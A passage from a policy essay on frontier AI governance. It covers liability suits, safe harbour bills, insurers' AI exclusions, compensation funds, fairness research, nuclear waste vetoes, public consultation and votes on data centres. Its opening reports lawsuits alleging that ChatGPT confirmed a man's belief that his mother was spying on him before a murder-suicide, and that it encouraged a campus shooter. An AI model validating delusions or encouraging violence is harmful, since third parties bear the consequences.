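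Two cases are closer to the risks of frontier AI because the victims were not the users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge let the case proceed alongside the state cases, partly because harm to someone else raises different questions from harm to a user (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In the other, a woman says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts widely accept this defence, bystanders will struggle to get compensation when someone misuses a model.

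Eight state attorneys general also brought coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence. They also raise the Hugging Face hack.

These suits could make developers' safety promises more believable by making them expensive to break. But like California's disclosure law, the suits could also lead developers to promise less, so they work better alongside rules that require specific commitments.

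*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects to relying on lawsuits to govern frontier development, because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would then write the first real safety standards. It accepts that lawsuits are useful once people are using a product. The objection is fair, but jurors are also ordinary citizens with no tie to the industry. A public that distrusts both developers and officials might respect a jury's verdict more than an expert's judgment.

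### Safe harbours and the law

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing its safety tests. It can reward good practice, but it works like the older shields and invites the same suspicion. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that liability was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A few days later he accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Amodei had publicly asked that month for a narrow antitrust waiver, which would not stop injured people from suing. But Bessent's argument shows how easily critics can use a request for legal protection as evidence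 against the company making it.

American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products. The RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models if the developers publish certain technical details. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

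The Illinois bill would give developers a large protection from liability in return for publishing a report, which doesn't show that a model is safe. It would also weaken liability for the harms where developers already expect to pay the smallest share of the cost. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it covered only modest harms and required developers to pass an audit by someone they had not chosen.

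Developers' support for any such law will probably attract suspicion. When *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill read as if business interests had won out over safety.

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and show that an AI system had harmed them. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because member states were unlikely to agree. A separate EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries, some psychological harm and damage to private property. It works better for an individual user with a provable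 injury than for a society-wide disaster.

### Insurers step back

Liability insurance could bring regular outside scrutiny, but many insurers are reducing their cover for AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). Insurers have also begun using standard wording, released in January 2026, to exclude some losses from generative AI (Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*). The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies such as those that protect company directors (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

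Insurers may have adopted these exclusions only because they can't yet price the risk. The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should push their customers to manage AI's risks instead of excluding those risks from coverage. That would be valuable, but an insurer has to understand a risk before it can charge careful customers less.

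Anthropic's share filing suggests that the insurance market is far from covering frontier AI. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company mentioned insurers' limited expertise and capacity in its warning about catastrophes. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance had not even fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

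### Could the older bargains work for AI?

The nuclear and vaccine bargains depended on harms that could be traced to a product and covered by a fund. Regulators also checked reactors and vaccines before anyone used them, so safety did not depend on the threat of lawsuits. Harm to chatbot users is partly traceable because transcripts record what the model wrote, though it can be hard to prove that the words caused a death. A frontier AI catastrophe could be impossible to trace and too expensive for any fund to cover, and most countries have no regulator that approves models in advance.

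The original reason for the shields also doesn't apply to frontier AI developers. Congress wanted to attract investors to nuclear power and keep companies making vaccines, whereas frontier developers have raised enormous sums while fully exposed to lawsuits. A government could therefore adopt similar compensation schemes without the shields. It could require developers to buy as much insurance as the market will sell and pay a levy into a fund for victims, who could claim without proving carelessness. Victims could still sue a reckless developer, but any payment from the fund would be deducted from their damages.

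Such a fund would be better for victims than years of litigation, but evidence from AI does not yet show that it would increase trust or acceptance. Surveys show that people want developers to be liable, but this doesn't mean they would trust developers who were. A fund could also backfire if every developer paid the same levy, because a careless developer would pay no more than its rivals and could still advertise that victims were protected. Linking the levy to audit results would reduce this problem, as long as developers didn't choose their own auditors.

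## Does giving the public a say make decisions legitimate?

A compensation fund pays people after an accident but gives them no influence over whether anyone takes the risk. Letting the public help make that decision might make AI safety governance more legitimate, even to people who dislike the result.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In Tyler's research on courts and the police, people cared whether they could tell their side of the story and whether officials were neutral, respectful and willing to explain themselves.

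People seem to find a procedure fairer when they are heard, even if what they say changes nothing. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target for how much to complete. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented too late to affect the target still thought the procedure was fairer than students who couldn't comment did, though less fair than students who commented beforehand did. Public consultation could therefore backfire if it calmed people without affecting the authority's plans.

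### Fair procedures and unwelcome outcomes

Much of this research concerns how officials treat one person, such as a driver at a traffic stop, but an AI safety rule affects millions of people who will never meet the regulator. Swedish political scientists studied decisions that affect whole groups in 27 experiments, varying both who made the decision and whether participants got the outcome they wanted. In some experiments, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to give to charity or spend on a celebration.

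In one of the experiments, 312 adults read about a decision on banning religious symbols in local schools. On scales from 0 to 1, they rated the process 0.285 fairer when citizens decided by referendum than when experts decided. Acceptance was 0.378 higher for each point of perceived fairness, so the referendum raised acceptance through fairness by about 0.11 (0.285 × 0.378). Its total effect on acceptance was 0.10. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.40, four times as much, and also made people rate the process as fairer.

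Eight of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts, and in five of them the vote made no significant difference to acceptance. It also rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians decided. Most participants were high school students, but the results for adults were similar. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports similar results from two experiments on the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour, while having influence over it generally made no difference.

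Earle and Siegrist found that fair procedures had no effect on trust among Americans who considered an issue morally important. Many people see AI as a threat to their jobs or their children's safety, so a fair hearing will probably not make them accept a decision they think is dangerous.

Authorities can still help the losing side after a decision. *It's Not Over When It's Over?* reports two survey experiments on school closures in Sweden, which suggest that authorities can make a decision more legitimate by explaining it, hearing objections and reducing the harm. The effect did not depend on how the authority had reached the decision.

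### Communities that could refuse nuclear waste

A hearing gives people less power than a veto. Finland and Sweden let municipalities refuse to host a permanent store for used nuclear fuel, while Nevada could only object to one at Yucca Mountain.

| | Finland | Sweden | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local power | Municipal veto | Municipal veto, which the government could override in narrow circumstances | State objection, which Congress could override |
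| Search for a site | Detailed studies of four sites | Initial studies in eight municipalities | Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in 1987 |
| Local decision | Eurajoki's council voted 20–7 in favour in 2000 | Östhammar's council voted in favour in 2020 | The governor objected in 2002 |
| What followed | Construction licence in 2015 | Construction began in 2025 | Congress overrode the objection, but the project lost its funding around 2010 |

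People in Sweden had reason to believe that a municipality could refuse a nuclear waste store, because they had seen it happen. Residents of Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities, voted against a store in the 1990s, and the waste company left. The power to refuse also helped make Slovic's imaginary citizens' board so reassuring.

Giving communities a veto also doesn't necessarily block a project that has several possible sites. If each of eight communities independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

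However, Finland and Sweden had other advantages. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power plants, so many residents knew the industry and depended on it for jobs. Nevada had no nuclear power plant, and its residents had lived through decades of nuclear weapons tests. People in the Nordic countries also tend to trust their governments more than Americans do.

Storuman and Malå help separate these explanations because they had the same veto as Östhammar but no nuclear plant, and both refused. A veto therefore doesn't create acceptance by itself, but it can make either a yes or a no legitimate.

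Money also played a part. The Swedish waste company and its owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two finalist municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the waste store. That split made the payment hard to see as a bribe, which may be why it did not provoke the reaction that Swiss residents had when economists asked them about compensation.

At Yucca Mountain, the result of a local veto would also have depended on whether officials defined "local" as the county or the state. Nye County, which contains the site, supported the project, while the state of Nevada opposed it.

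### The "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003, Britain's government funded a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops but gave the public no veto. An independent board ran the debate, called "GM Nation?", with hundreds of public meetings and smaller discussion groups. Participants returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents said that Britain should never grow GM crops.

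The people who filled them in were not typical. In a random national survey that summer, about 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% took neither side. Volunteering can easily produce such a gap. If opponents make up 36% of the population but are five times as likely as others to attend a meeting, they will make up 74% of the audience. Taylor-Gooby reports in *Social Divisions of Trust* that the official evaluators also thought the debate had probably overstated the opposition.

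Turcanu, Perko and Laes (2013), in *Public participation processes related to nuclear research installations*, surveyed 1,020 Belgians and found that people with a less favourable view of nuclear energy were more willing to take part in decisions about it, as were people who knew more about it. An open meeting about AI would probably also attract worried and well-informed people, and officials could use that to dismiss its conclusions.

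In a survey that Taylor-Gooby cites, 81% supported public consultation on science, but about 70% thought the British government did not listen to the results. The "GM Nation?" debate encouraged this suspicion by finishing before the results of the government's own crop trials came out. In March 2004 ministers approved one type of GM maize in principle, but its maker abandoned it within weeks, complaining about the conditions of the approval.

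The debate still seems to have had some influence, since Taylor-Gooby thinks it helped turn the government away from its original preference. But nobody had said beforehand what result would change the policy. Opponents could therefore see the maize approval as proof that ministers had ignored them, while supporters could say that an unrepresentative group had discouraged a useful technology.

### What could the public change about AI?

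Developers have run most of the best-known exercises in public participation on AI, and the public's power in them has been small.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The principles for an experimental model |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams with grants of $100,000, and the people they recruited | Nothing directly, since the teams were testing methods |
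| OpenAI's collective alignment project, 2025 | About 1,000 people from several countries | OpenAI's written rules for its models, if the company agreed |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | Members of the public in the United States and India | Nothing directly, since companies received only advice |
| Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, 2025 | More than 11,000 people | Nothing directly, since the government received only advice |

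Anthropic's exercise went furthest technically. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked participants to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of their ideas overlapped with the company's own list. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The public's model showed less social bias and was about as capable. In 2024 the company added a disability rights principle from the exercise to those it used for Claude. Participants therefore had some effect on a real product, but Anthropic decided which idea to adopt.

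In these exercises, people mostly gave their views on how a model should behave. They did not get to decide whether a developer should release a dangerous model, how fast it should build the next one, or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. A developer gives up little by inviting advice it can ignore, so the invitation is weak evidence of good intentions. A promise in advance to follow the result would be stronger evidence, especially on a question that affected the company's revenue.

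Deliberation has an advantage over a poll because participants hear from experts and discuss the question before answering. Organisers can also recruit a cross-section of the public by lottery, which reduces the self-selection that was a problem for "GM Nation?". But people who didn't take part have to trust whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing, and they have a reason not to if a developer paid for the event.

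Government sponsorship doesn't remove this suspicion either. In October 2025, Canada gave people 30 days to respond to a consultation on its AI strategy. Civil society groups complained that this was too short and that industry had too much influence over the strategy, and in early 2026 they launched a rival "People's Consultation on AI". No government appears to have given a citizens' assembly binding power over frontier AI.

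### Voting on data centres

Some Americans have formal power over the data centres that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. Citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Towns with strong opposition were more likely to hold a vote, so the result does not represent the whole country.

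These votes varied in force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted advisory questions as well as bans and zoning referendums. Residents elsewhere may have no vote. Harb's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research* (2026) reports that the University of Michigan is pursuing a data centre in Ypsilanti Township despite local opposition.

Local consent can also help a project. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on very large data centres, but the governor vetoed it because it had no exemption for a data centre that the town of Jay had already approved (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, 2026).

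### Is the opposition really about AI companies?

University of Virginia researchers conclude in the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (UVA National Security Institute, 2026) that opposition to data centres is largely a judgment on the AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 809 American adults each judged one facility that might open within ten miles of their home. Data centres were less welcome than warehouses or nuclear plants, but more welcome than landfills. Respondents also thought data centre developers were the most likely of the four kinds of developer to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

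The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Because the researchers assigned the facilities at random, they can show that people dislike data centres more than warehouses, but not why. People may distrust the builders because they dislike data centres, just as shoppers' views of GM food affected whom they trusted. Warehouses made people think of Amazon, yet they were the most welcome facility, apparently because people expected jobs from them. Association with a large technology company therefore can't fully explain the opposition to data centres.

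Opponents of AI data centres mostly cite local effects. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% opposed a local AI data centre in March 2026, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. When Gallup asked opponents why in April, half mentioned resources such as water and energy. Only 14% mentioned dislike or distrust of AI, and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. So at most about a quarter gave either of those two reasons, although some people may have mentioned water because they thought it sounded more respectable.

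Another survey suggests that opposition to data centres has little to do with living near one. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports a poll of 6,872 registered voters by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, in which only 8% of opponents said they lived near a data centre. But Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, so many opponents may have one nearby without knowing it. Milltown also advises leading AI labs (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026).

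Opposition can also grow while views of AI stay much the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres rose 12 points after March, while expectations of AI and views on regulating it hardly moved. People may have learned more about the local drawbacks, or they may have already distrusted AI and begun to express that distrust by opposing data centres. Maura Austin, one of the Virginia researchers, favours the second explanation in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026).

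Distrust can also lead residents to give a data centre's promised benefits less weight than its local drawbacks. A resident who thinks promised jobs have only a 30% chance of appearing will value the promise at less than a third of what the jobs would be worth, while the noise and water use seem certain. The think tank Third Way found that Americans would support data centres only if their communities gained substantially, and that they did not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests.

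Many opponents might accept a payment they could count on. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults. The median person who did not support a local data centre wanted a one-time $10,000 tax rebate to change their mind, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that much of the opposition is negotiable, except among a sizable minority. Overall, distrust of AI companies probably strengthens the opposition without being its main cause.

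Voting against data centres is a suitable way for people to protect their water supply, but it does little to address worries about frontier AI. Bove reports that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. However, a developer can often build somewhere else, and no local vote decides how it tests a model. People may vote against data centres partly because they have no formal say over the technology itself.

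### Who is the affected public?

The Nordic vetoes worked because a community that refused a project was protected from it, and the project went elsewhere. A local veto does not give the same protection against frontier AI, because residents of a town that refuses a data centre are still exposed to a dangerous model that a developer trains in another town.

A veto for everyone at risk would be almost impossible to satisfy. A waste company needs only one community to agree, but an AI developer would need every community to agree. Even if each of 195 countries independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a project, the chance that all of them agreed would be 0.95¹⁹⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. A global majority vote would avoid this problem, but the losing side would still bear the risk.

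The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say in it, almost everyone in the world should have a say in almost everything. That is fairly reasonable for a decision that might cause a global catastrophe, though it sounds extravagant for most others. An assembly chosen by lottery could approximate giving everyone a say. If it had 1,000 members and matched the world's population, about 40 would be American and about 350 would come from India or China. The United States, which would have to enforce many of the assembly's decisions, would be unlikely to give it binding power.

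A national assembly could have legal power over the developers in its country, but it would leave out most of the people at risk. Inviting members from abroad could make it seem more legitimate to the rest of the world but less so at home, where citizens might ask why foreigners should help decide the fate of a domestic industry.

Time is another obstacle. Finland issued its construction licence 15 years after Eurajoki's council voted, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. Citizens could more realistically deliberate on rules that outlast any one model, such as how much risk is acceptable or what should happen after a serious incident. Experts would still need to judge whether a model meets those rules, and the government would have to say beforehand what it would do with the citizens' conclusions.
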